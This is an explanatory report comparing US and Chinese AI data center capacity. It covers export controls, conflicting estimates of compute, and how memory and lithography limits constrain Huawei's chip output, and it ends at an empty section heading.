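# US–China competition in AI data centers and the role of state industrial mobilisation

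## What an AI data center needs and who builds it in each country

An AI data center is a building or campus full of specialised computers that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States and China. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks where AI chips end up, puts the American share since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%.

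Both countries are building AI data centers quickly. In the United States, private companies choose the sites and pay for nearly all of the work. In China, both private and state-owned companies build them, while ministries set targets and favour particular regions. This is a form of state industrial mobilisation, a government's use of plans, finance, state firms, rules and procurement to direct industrial capacity to a national goal. *Full Stack* (2025), a study by the American think tank RAND, describes a debate in Washington that sometimes treats AI as a race to artificial general intelligence, and one in Beijing that is more about its use in factories, hospitals and farms.

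### Inside the building

Ordinary data centers host websites, email, video and company records. The United States has over 5,000 data centers, many of them ordinary ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Cloud Computing* (2026). The main chip in an ordinary data center is the central processing unit (CPU), which works through varied tasks largely in sequence. A modern AI model consists mostly of multiplications and additions, a great many of which can be done at the same time. The graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed for drawing images on screens, suits that work far better. A large AI site holds tens of thousands of GPUs or similar chips, sometimes hundreds of thousands. Its compute capacity is the amount of calculation those chips could do if they all ran at their rated speed.

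A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly, so chip makers put high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked in layers, right beside the processor.

Networking matters for a similar reason. No single chip can train a large model, so thousands of them have to exchange results continually, and slow links leave them idle. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, connects its GPUs with a technology called NVLink. After the US government restricted Nvidia's A100 chip in 2022, the company made a version for China, the A800, and cut its NVLink speed from 600 gigabytes a second to 400 to comply with the rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

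Operators pack the chips tightly into cabinets called racks because shorter links between chips are faster. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a common rack, Nvidia's NVL72. It stands a little over two metres tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. The electricity turns into more heat than fans alone can remove, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to a water circuit. Large chillers or cooling towers outside then release it into the air.

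Electricity limits what a data center can do, so builders give its size in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). A data center that draws 100 MW around the clock uses about as much electricity as 80,000 average American households. Published figures may refer to either IT power, which is the electricity available to the computers alone, or facility power, which also includes cooling and other losses. Facility power is 20 to 50% higher, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*, so comparing one country's IT power with another's facility power can produce an error of up to 50%.

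### Training and inference

The computers do two main kinds of work. The first, training, produces the model. Software runs through vast amounts of text and other data and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions are good. Ostrovsky (2026) estimates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that this takes around 10^26 calculations for a recent leading model. If everyone on Earth did one calculation every second, they would need about 400 million years to do that many.

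Inference means running the finished model for users. A single response takes roughly 10^14 calculations on Ostrovsky's figures, so one training run takes as many calculations as a trillion responses. ChatGPT had about a billion users a week in June 2026, and a thousand responses to each of them would reach that total. AI agents, which work through long tasks with little supervision, use much more computation per request. A country with many users therefore needs a lot of capacity even if it trains few models.

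The final training run is also a small part of the cost of developing a model. Ostrovsky notes that AI companies use many times as much computing on experiments, dead ends and versions they never release.

Training and inference make different demands on a site. A training run works best on one large group of chips with fast links between them. Developers can spread a run over several sites, but the extra connections add points of failure. Inference is easier to split because one user's request seldom depends on another's, and it can run far from the user. In an example from Epoch AI, a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to get from Texas to Tokyo, while a model needs around ten seconds to write a thousand words. Self-driving cars and some games cannot tolerate much delay, but most chatbot users would not notice it. Cheap power therefore matters more than being near a city. This is part of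 the case for China's East Data, West Computing programme, which since 2022 has aimed to serve demand in the east from the energy-rich west.

### From chip design to customer

Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD design chips in the United States and sell them to other companies. Google and Amazon design their own chips, the TPU and Trainium. In China, RAND lists Huawei (with its Ascend series), Cambricon and Biren as designers of general-purpose AI chips, while Baidu and Alibaba design chips of their own. All these firms rely on electronic design automation, the software for laying out a chip's circuits, and American companies are strong suppliers of it. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and those who move to Huawei's chips have to switch to CANN, a less mature system.

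Few chip designers own a factory. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the chips that Nvidia and AMD design, along with most of the world's other advanced processors. Its nearest Chinese counterpart is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) in Shanghai. Both manufacturers depend on machines from a handful of suppliers. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan for lithography, the stage that prints circuit patterns on silicon with light, and Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA in the United States for other stages. US rules and matching Dutch and Japanese ones keep the most advanced of these machines out of China.

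High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from different factories than the processor, mainly those of SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. ChangXin Memory Technologies leads China's effort to make it. Some experts think HBM limits China's output of AI chips more than the processor does. Advanced packaging, another specialised step, joins the processor and its memory into one unit.

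Server makers then mount the chips on boards with CPUs, network equipment and power supplies. Super Micro Computer is one of the American firms that do this, and Inspur, H3C, Lenovo and Huawei do it in China.

The computers in an AI data center cost more than the building. Epoch AI gives figures, for example, for the Stargate site that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas: $32 billion for construction and equipment, an 875-acre plot, a few thousand construction workers and about two years of work. Such a site also needs a grid connection, and waiting for one has delayed many projects in the United States. Some companies avoid the wait by generating power on site, usually with natural gas turbines. Diesel generators provide backup if the main supply fails.

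Customers are at the end of the chain. Some data center owners use the machines for their own products, and others rent them out over the internet as cloud computing. Customers can be in a different country from the chips. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* explains that Chinese companies have rented computing power in Singapore and other places to train and run their models. A count of chips by country therefore may not show who is using them.

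### Who builds and who plans

A hyperscaler is a company that owns very large data centers and rents out computing. The biggest American ones are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Epoch AI also counts Oracle and Meta, although Meta has built mainly for its own services. The five held an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Kuehn and Chawla's *Behind the Billions* lists company-wide investment plans for 2026 of $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google's parent Alphabet, $175 billion at Microsoft and $130–145 billion at Meta. Those sums also cover warehouses and offices, but much of the money goes to AI and cloud computing.

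The American AI labs are partly customers of these companies and partly builders. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has its Stargate sites, and the developer Crusoe is building the one in Abilene. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, works with Amazon on a group of data centers called Project Rainier. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, built its Colossus sites in Tennessee.

In the United States, state and local governments make most land-use and permit decisions for AI data centers, and county officials can block a project. No federal department plans their construction.

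China's large private builders are Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Huawei. Alibaba began in online shopping and now runs a leading cloud business and develops the Qwen models. Tencent owns the messaging service WeChat. ByteDance created TikTok and is among the heaviest users of AI computing in the country. Huawei, a telecommunications equipment maker, covers more of the supply chain than the others. It designs chips, assembles servers, sells cloud services and has its own AI data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Smaller Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot train models on computing capacity they own or rent. RAND credits private technology firms, more than the state, with most of the growth in Chinese AI.

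However, the state has its own builders. The central government controls the telephone and internet carriers China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, which own the country's long-distance fibre networks, run many data centers and sell cloud services in competition with Alibaba and Huawei. They can also build where a purely commercial firm might hesitate.

Two central government bodies do most of the planning in China. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) drafts the country's economic plans and strongly influences which regions get major projects. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees telecommunications and electronics and sets goals for computing capacity. Provinces and cities add their own support, such as investment funds and vouchers that cut the price of computing for local firms.

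### US export controls, October 2022 to November 2026

Export controls are rules that require a licence to supply certain goods or services abroad, in this case advanced chips, chip-making tools and related services to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and grants or refuses the licences. According to CSIS, the early controls covered finished chips first, then the software and machinery for making chips, and then the components for building that machinery.

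Later steps were less orderly. The Trump administration halted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and reversed that decision three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025). In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they still needed a licence to supply foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Law firms track the changes for their clients in publications such as Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

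| Date | Subject | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Advanced chips, supercomputer items and chip-making equipment | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| January 2023 | Extension of the 2022 rules to Macau | Congressional Research Service |
| 17 October 2023 | Chips just below the 2022 limits; more equipment | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 2 December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory; more equipment | Covington |
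| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system; checks by chip factories and packagers | Congressional Research Service |
| April 2025 | Halt to sales of Nvidia's H20 | Becher |
| 13 May 2025 | Decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule; warning about Huawei's Ascend chips | Congressional Research Service |
| July–August 2025 | Return of the H20, and of AMD's MI308, under licence | Congressional Research Service |
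| 30 September 2025 | Affiliates Rule, on firms at least half owned by blacklisted companies | Dechert |
| 10 November 2025 | One-year suspension of the Affiliates Rule | Dechert |
| 15 January 2026 | Case-by-case review for chips such as Nvidia's H200 | Baker McKenzie |
| 31 May 2026 | Guidance on foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 9 November 2026 | Longer suspension of the Affiliates Rule, to 10 January 2027 | Dechert |
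| 19 November 2026 | Remote access to chips in data centers; exports to five more countries; formal end of most of the AI Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster |

People in Washington and Beijing are arguing about questions that the budgets and rules don't settle. They disagree about which country has more computing capacity and how wide the gap is. They also disagree about what the Chinese state adds to what Alibaba, Tencent and other companies would have built anyway, and about what a country gains from capacity, whether in better AI, economic growth or military strength.

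## Measuring the gap in compute capacity

Published comparisons of American and Chinese computing capacity disagree about which country is ahead. Qian and Liu (2025), in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*, cite figures from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, that give China 39% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States 31%. According to Epoch AI's figures, the United States has about seven times as much as China. Some of the analysts behind these numbers count buildings or electricity, while others count chips or calculations per second. They also differ on whether to assign a chip to the country where it is located or to its owner's home country.

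### Buildings and electricity

The simplest measure is the number of facilities. Qian and Liu give 5,381 data centers for the United States and about 449 for China, a ratio of about twelve to one. This count weights a small server building the same as a campus with hundreds of thousands of GPUs. The Chinese figure is also hard to believe, because *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) reports 633 large and very large data centers in China in 2023, more than the supposed total for all sizes.

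Counts of large AI clusters are somewhat more useful. China had 42 clusters of 10,000 AI chips at the end of 2025, according to People's Daily Online's *中国のAI演算能力規模が世界2位に 報告書* (2026). By September 2026 it had 52 with more than 10,000 chips each, according to *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's account of a Chinese computing conference. But a cluster of 10,000 old chips counts the same as one of 100,000 new ones.

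Electricity is a better guide to size. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the totals at 56 gigawatts for the United States and 24 for China, which cuts the American lead to 2.3 to 1. For its *Datacenter Industry Model*, the firm tracks more than 5,000 sites through property records, permits, public records requests and satellite images, then checks the result against shipments of AI chips.

Much of the 56 gigawatts given for one country probably goes to ordinary computing rather than AI. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the power needs of all the world's AI chips at a little over 10 gigawatts in January 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a data center draws roughly twice as much power as the chips inside it, so AI sites worldwide needed perhaps 20 gigawatts at the time.

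Analysts also measure a data center's power capacity at different points. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* gives the example of a 400 MW site where about 360 MW reaches the computing hardware, with 48 MW going to standard CPUs and storage and the other 312 MW to GPUs. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, the rated draw of the AI chips alone would be closer to 200 MW. A database could therefore list the same site at anywhere from 200 to 400 MW.

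Estimates of how much capacity is under construction also differ. Sightline Climate, another data provider, estimated that the United States would add about 12 gigawatts in 2026 and that builders had started work on only about 5. SemiAnalysis replied that its satellite images showed more than 5 gigawatts under construction at the two largest hyperscalers alone. Specialists differ this much about the United States, where many permits and utility filings are public, so a precise figure for China is unlikely.

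### Exaflops and H100-equivalents

Chinese officials measure capacity in exaflops (EFLOPS). One exaflops is a billion billion arithmetic operations per second, and a petaflops is a thousandth of that. The unit means little without the number format, which is how many binary digits a chip uses for each number. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021) lists the usual formats as 64 bits (FP64) for scientific work, 32 bits (FP32) for graphics and 16 bits (FP16) for AI. Shorter numbers are less exact, but AI models can work with less precision, and chips process shorter numbers much faster. Nvidia's H100, for example, is rated at about 0.99 petaflops with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers.

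Mixing number formats can produce very large errors. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compared an official Chinese total of 1,882 exaflops with China's capacity in the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers. The 6,000-fold gap is not evidence of a hidden reserve, because the Chinese total covers AI chips across the whole country at 16 bits, while the Top500 measures speed on a 64-bit test and includes only machines whose owners enter them.

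China's official series has also changed number format. According to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), China had 280 EFLOPS in total at the end of 2024, of which 90 were "intelligent", the official term for AI computing. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, reports that intelligent capacity alone had reached 788 EFLOPS in FP16 six months later. The older figures were probably in FP32, since Hanso gives the government's goal for 2025 as 300 EFLOPS in that format. The increase therefore does not mean that China installed nine times as many AI chips in half a year.

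The H100-equivalent (H100e) avoids some of this confusion. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the H100's figure, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. If a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed, which can give an older chip about half the score it would get in a purely 16-bit comparison.

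H100e measures only rated speed, not memory or the links between chips, which matter a great deal for inference. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in one year, while its rated 8-bit capacity grew 2.6 times. H100e also leaves out software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that buggy programming tools for Chinese chips will keep Chinese developers preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years. A Chinese H100e therefore probably does less useful work than an American one.

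### Located, owned and used capacity

When a Chinese developer rents an Nvidia chip in Singapore from an American cloud company, the chip can be counted as Singaporean by location, American by ownership or Chinese by use. Location determines which government can inspect the chip or cut off its electricity, and ownership determines who earns the rent. Use is the closest measure of who can build better AI.

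The split of 72% to 10% between the United States and China is a count by location. Epoch AI derived it from customs records and added the chips that China makes itself. An earlier count of large clusters gave a similar American share. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025.

China's share is lower when measured by ownership. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and their share had been falling. Google owned about 5 million H100e, or roughly a quarter of the total. These figures imply that the world total was about 20 million H100e and that Chinese companies owned about 1 million. The five largest American hyperscalers together owned about 14 million,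 some of it outside the United States.

Smuggled chips, which the ownership estimate leaves out, explain much of the difference between 5% and 10%. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100e, or about 3% of the world total. Including these chips would raise China's share to more than 8%. Customs data can reveal some of them. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The ownership and location estimates also cover different periods, since the location figures run into 2026.

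Use is the hardest to measure, because companies seldom disclose how they divide their machines. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers had access to at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and xAI 0.6 million. OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of theirs. The ranges are wide, and Google DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million.

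The explorer does not include Chinese developers, and adding up the chips their companies own would not show how much compute they use. Alibaba or ByteDance can rent machines abroad that are counted in neither the Chinese ownership total nor the Chinese location total. China's share of use is therefore probably higher than its share of ownership, but nobody has determined precisely by how much.

### The estimates side by side

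Tao cites an older Epoch AI estimate that gives the United States about 70% and China 15%, and a RAND assessment that the American advantage in high-performance clusters could be tenfold. In September 2026 Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering put China at 21% of global computing capacity and the United States at 46%, according to Global Times' *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (2026).

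| Source | What it covers | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and Liu | Number of data centers | 5,381 | about 449 | 12 to 1 |
| Epoch AI | AI chips by owner, end of 2025 | 71% (five companies) | just over 5% | about 14 to 1 |
| Epoch AI | AI chips by location, since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | 7 to 1 |
| Tao, citing Epoch AI | AI compute, 2025 | about 70% | about 15% | 5 to 1 |
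| SemiAnalysis | Data center electricity | 56 GW | 24 GW | 2.3 to 1 |
| Global Times | Computing capacity, September 2026 | 46% | 21% | 2.2 to 1 |
| Qian and Liu, citing CAICT | AI computing capacity | 31% | 39% | 0.8 to 1 |

CAICT's claim is the only one that puts China ahead, and its origin is unclear. The reference in Qian and Liu's paper links to CAICT's 2021 white paper, but The Hindu's *China's closing the AI gap with U.S* reported that white paper's AI shares as 52% for China and 19% for the United States. The 39% and 31% figures therefore probably come from a later edition.

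CAICT's method helps explain such high Chinese shares. In 2021 its researchers multiplied worldwide shipments of AI chips in each of the previous six years by the average speed of that year's chips, then converted the result to FP32. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022) used the same method for whole AI servers. An average treats a server full of Nvidia's best GPUs the same as one with modest chips for recognising faces in video. If the researchers applied a worldwide average to each country, they would have overstated the capacity of whichever country bought more of the slower servers. Shipment data can also miss chips like Google's TPUs, which for years Google made almost entirely for its own data centers.

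The early white papers are also old for this industry. CAICT put the world's AI computing capacity at 232 EFLOPS (FP32) in 2021, before ChatGPT, the first US chip controls and most of the American build-out. China's government no longer supports the claim. Its National Data Administration ranked the country second in the world in June 2026, People's Daily Online reported.

Wu's split of 46% and 21% may cover more than AI. In CAICT's count for 2021, ordinary servers made up 369 of the world's 615 EFLOPS, and China had 33% of the combined total. The American lead is smaller in ordinary computing than in AI computing, so a broad measure makes the two countries look closer than a count of AI chips does.

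### Converting China's official figures

China's official totals are a useful check on foreign estimates once both are in the same unit. The latest target comes from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *信息通信行业发展"十五五"规划* (2026), a five-year plan for the communications industry. A table in the plan gives 1,590 EFLOPS of intelligent computing for 2025 and a target of 9,800 EFLOPS for 2030, but doesn't specify the number format for either figure.

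The format is almost certainly FP16. The National Data Administration's total for the end of 2025 was 1.59 million petaflops, which is the same amount, and its report specified FP16. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, also gave FP16 as the format for the March 2026 total. The June 2026 total of 2,185 EFLOPS had no stated format, but Global Times reported growth of 177% over the year to June, and the June 2025 total of 788 EFLOPS (FP16) would grow to 2,183 EFLOPS at that rate.

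An H100 delivers about 0.99 petaflops in FP16. Dividing the June 2026 figure of 2,185 EFLOPS (2,185,000 petaflops) by 0.99 gives about 2.2 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

| Date | Official total (EFLOPS) | Million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.8 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.9 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.6 |
| 2030 (target) | 9,800 | 9.9 |

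The official total of 1.6 million for December 2025 is close to outside estimates made by other methods. Epoch AI's estimates of about 1 million H100e in Chinese ownership and a median of 660,000 smuggled H100e add up to about 1.7 million. Some of that agreement may be coincidence, because the two totals may not cover the same chips. The ministry's plan doesn't list the chips it covers, operators may not report smuggled ones, and the official total may include old or weak chips that Epoch AI leaves out. By either count, China's stock at the end of 2025 was about as large as what OpenAI alone was using.

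The official total rose unusually fast in late 2025. 24 Chasa reported that the September 2026 total was 146% higher than a year earlier, which implies about 1,050 EFLOPS in September 2025. The total then rose by about half in the last three months of 2025, compared with 16 to 19% in each quarter since. Officials may have added existing facilities to the count, or a lot of construction may have finished at once. Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* (2026) reports a forecast of 2,576.5 EFLOPS for 2026 from the market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur. The 87.9% growth rate implies about 1,370 EFLOPS in 2025, which is lower than the official figure.

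The 2030 target looks small beside American supply. It comes to 9.9 million H100e for the whole country, including existing capacity, while Nvidia is expected to ship about 23 million in 2026 alone. If the ministry meant 8-bit speeds, the target would be only about 5 million. However, the target is a poor forecast because it requires growth of about 44% a year from 2025, and China's total has recently been growing much faster. Even at the slower pace of 2026, the country would pass the target of 9,800 EFLOPS around the end of 2028.

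### Horinger and Colossus 2

A comparison of two sites shows why measuring capacity in gigawatts makes China look closer to the US than it is in computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Ascend 910B and 910C chips, at 81,000 H100e and 170 MW of IT power since August 2026. The site has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world. This implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.16 million H100e. Colossus 2 had an estimated 946 MW of IT power in September 2026, so the Huawei site had about 18% of its power.

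Dividing capacity by power gives about 480 H100e per megawatt at Huawei's Horinger site and about 1,200 at Colossus 2, so Horinger needs about two and a half times as much electricity for the same rated speed.

These figures are remote estimates. Epoch AI's analysts judged that a building at Horinger was running if satellite images showed coloured streaks from the spinning fans of its cooling towers. They estimated its power from the cooling equipment and its computing capacity from Huawei's disclosures and the efficiency of the chips. They also assumed that about 76% of the racks were in use, the reported rate for the surrounding development zone. Any error in their assumptions about Ascend chips would therefore affect the figure of 480. The 7% is also rounded, so the figure for Colossus 2 could be anywhere from about 1,140 to 1,320 H100e per megawatt.

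Neither Colossus 2 nor Horinger is typical of its country. Many Chinese data centers have Nvidia chips, which provide more computing power per megawatt than Huawei's. OpenAI, a leading American developer, used about 1.74 million H100e on 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or roughly 920 per megawatt, well below Colossus 2's figure a year later. Horinger's average may fall to about 400 H100e per megawatt in early 2028, when a new building with Ascend 950 chips should be running. Epoch AI projects that the site will then have 141,000 H100e and 351 MW.

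Even so, the comparison explains much of the difference between SemiAnalysis's estimate in gigawatts and Epoch AI's in chips. If every megawatt in each country performs like those at these two sites, an American lead of 2.3 to 1 in electricity becomes 6 to 1 in computing. With OpenAI's figure of 920 in place of the Colossus 2 figure, it becomes about 4.5 to 1. Ordinary data centers, which use a large part of the electricity in both countries, could account for the remaining difference from 7 to 1.

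### What hidden capacity could change

China's AI computing capacity is harder to measure than America's. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's data on large clusters and treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound because they covered only verified systems. Secret military or government machines could also be missing from China's official total.

Most of what the ownership estimate leaves out would raise China's share. Smuggled chips add to the compute in the country, and machines rented abroad add to the compute Chinese companies can use. The estimate for smuggling alone ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e through 2025. Adding that to the 1 million H100e in the ownership estimate gives China between 6 and 13% of the world total.

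Other errors run the opposite way. Rated speed overstates what Chinese chips achieve in practice, and some Chinese capacity sits idle. Epoch AI counts most chips when the manufacturer records the sale, which can be weeks or months before they are switched on. This inflates the totals of whoever is buying fastest, and in recent years the biggest buyers have been American. Epoch AI's estimates for individual companies are also uncertain. Google's stock of TPUs, for example, could be between 3.1 and 4.5 million H100e.

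None of these errors is large enough to explain the whole gap between China and the United States. To match the five American hyperscalers at the end of 2025, Chinese companies would have needed about 13 million H100e more than the 1 million Epoch AI counted. That shortfall is eight times the highest estimate of smuggling.

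## Where China's AI chips come from

Chinese companies buy AI chips designed by Huawei and other domestic firms, import American ones under licence, buy smuggled ones, or rent time on chips in other countries. The official total of 2.6 million H100-equivalents (H100e) in September 2026 excludes rented chips because they are outside China.

### Huawei's output in 2026

A chip company's yearly output of computing power is the number of chips it makes multiplied by the speed of each one. Epoch AI estimates both figures for Nvidia and Huawei. Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI compute that China produces.

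| | Chips in 2026 | Average speed per chip | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1.5 million | 0.59 H100e | 0.88 million H100e |
| Nvidia | 5.9 million | 3.9 H100e | 23 million H100e |
| Nvidia's lead | 3.9 times | 6.6 times | 26 times |

Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each is nearly seven times as fast. Huawei's total computing output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's by Epoch AI's central estimate, and at most 6% across its ranges.

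If 0.88 million H100e is 80% of Chinese production, China's designers will together make about 1.1 million in 2026. That fits the official figures reasonably well. China's total rose by about 1 million H100e in the first nine months of the year, and domestic production at this rate would supply roughly 0.8 million in that time.

Epoch AI estimated the 1.5 million chips from the memory that Huawei could get, and the Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expects the same number. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* describes a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that Huawei could make about 750,000 chips this year, half as many. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is real. Liang may have meant a single model, since Huawei reportedly plans to ship 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR alone.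 If 750,000 is the total for all models, Nvidia's lead is around 50 times.

The rest of Epoch AI's 1.5 million is 430,000 older Ascend 910C chips and 320,000 of the 950DT, a version of the 950 with faster memory. Both 950s have about half the rated speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The totals imply that a 910C is worth about 0.8 H100e, more than its successors. This is partly because the 910C has no native support for FP8, the 8-bit format in which Epoch AI rates the other chips, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's instead. The 910C is also larger, with two silicon dies of about 665 square millimetres each, which Huawei shrank to about 400 in the 950.

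Many of those larger dies came from Taiwan. In 2024 Huawei got around the export controls by buying roughly $500 million of wafers, the silicon discs that hold the dies, from TSMC through a company called Sophgo. Engineers who took a 910C apart also found memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei's past output is therefore a poor guide to what China can make without foreign parts.

### Why memory limits output now

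High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is important for AI chips because a chip has to reread much of the model from memory each time the model produces a word. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest memory maker, has only begun to produce HBM in quantity.

In the last months of 2024, Chinese companies prepared for US controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by buying about 13 million stacks of it. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei and expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

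Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year, only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Another 510,000 use stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM, and these account for over 40% of Huawei's output in H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's figures.

The 750,000 chips of the 950PR type probably have no HBM. Their memory seems closer to the low-power kind in phones, and it delivers 1.6 terabytes a second, half as much as the 910C's. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage of inference, in which the model processes the user's prompt. This stage involves a lot of calculation for each byte of data, so slow memory reduces performance less. The 950DT, which has HBM, is for the second stage, in which the model generates its answer.

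If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the chips it made in 2026 would have the computing power of about 120,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia would produce nearly 200 times as much. Epoch AI attributes this gap to Nvidia having more usable HBM and its chips pairing more computing power with each gigabyte.

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei, Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
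| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total output | about 200 times | about 100 times |

The forecast for 2028 assumes that CXMT expands from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Huawei would then make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s a year, and Nvidia nearly 100 million.

The table also shows why chip speed matters more over time. If Huawei had as much HBM as Nvidia, its output would be a little over a third of Nvidia's in 2026 but only a ninth in 2028, because Nvidia's chips will have improved faster. Memory would still be a slightly larger handicap than chip speed in 2028, but the memory gap would be shrinking while the speed gap grew.

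Epoch AI also tried assumptions more generous to Huawei. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would make about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's output. If China's memory industry grew very fast until 2030, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100e that year, up from 0.88 million. Nvidia would still make about seven times as many, even if its output stopped growing in 2028.

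The forecasts for 2028 are much less certain than those for 2026. Nvidia has not settled the design of Rubin Ultra, its main chip for that year, and a worldwide memory shortage may lead it to fit less HBM than it planned. Epoch AI still finds a lead of more than 20 times across the full range of its estimates through 2028.

### What SMIC's machines do to density and yield

SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, can't buy lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Its older machines use light with a longer wavelength, so SMIC has to print the finest layers in several passes. Each pass takes time, costs money and adds a chance of error.

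The patterns are also coarser. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors (the tiny switches that do the calculating) into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead through 2030, since China probably won't have its own advanced lithography machines before then.

Huawei could make up for low density with bigger dies, but a bigger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies, known as the yield, is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. In an example from Epoch AI, if 70% of one of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies from the same factory would. The formula gives about 18% for a die the size of the 910C's and 35% for one the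 size of the 950's, so a wafer of the smaller dies would contain about twice as much working silicon. The 70% is an assumption, not SMIC's actual yield, but the example shows why Huawei shrank its dies when it could no longer rely on TSMC.

Huawei still plans to double the speed of its chips in each of the next two generations, which means a fourfold gain by the Ascend 970 in late 2028. SMIC's next process is only about 20% denser, so most of the gain must come from putting more or larger dies in each package. Every extra die makes a failed package more expensive. If the plan works, the 970 will come close to the speed of Nvidia's B200, a chip from late 2024.

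Stacking two layers of transistors could raise density without better lithography. Huawei calls its method LogicFolding and reports a 54% gain in density on a 2026 phone chip. But heat is a much bigger problem in an AI chip, which draws hundreds of watts, than in a phone chip, which draws perhaps 10. Huawei doesn't plan a stacked Ascend until 2030. Nvidia's Feynman chips, made on a much denser process, should have stacked layers in 2028.

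### The case for Huawei

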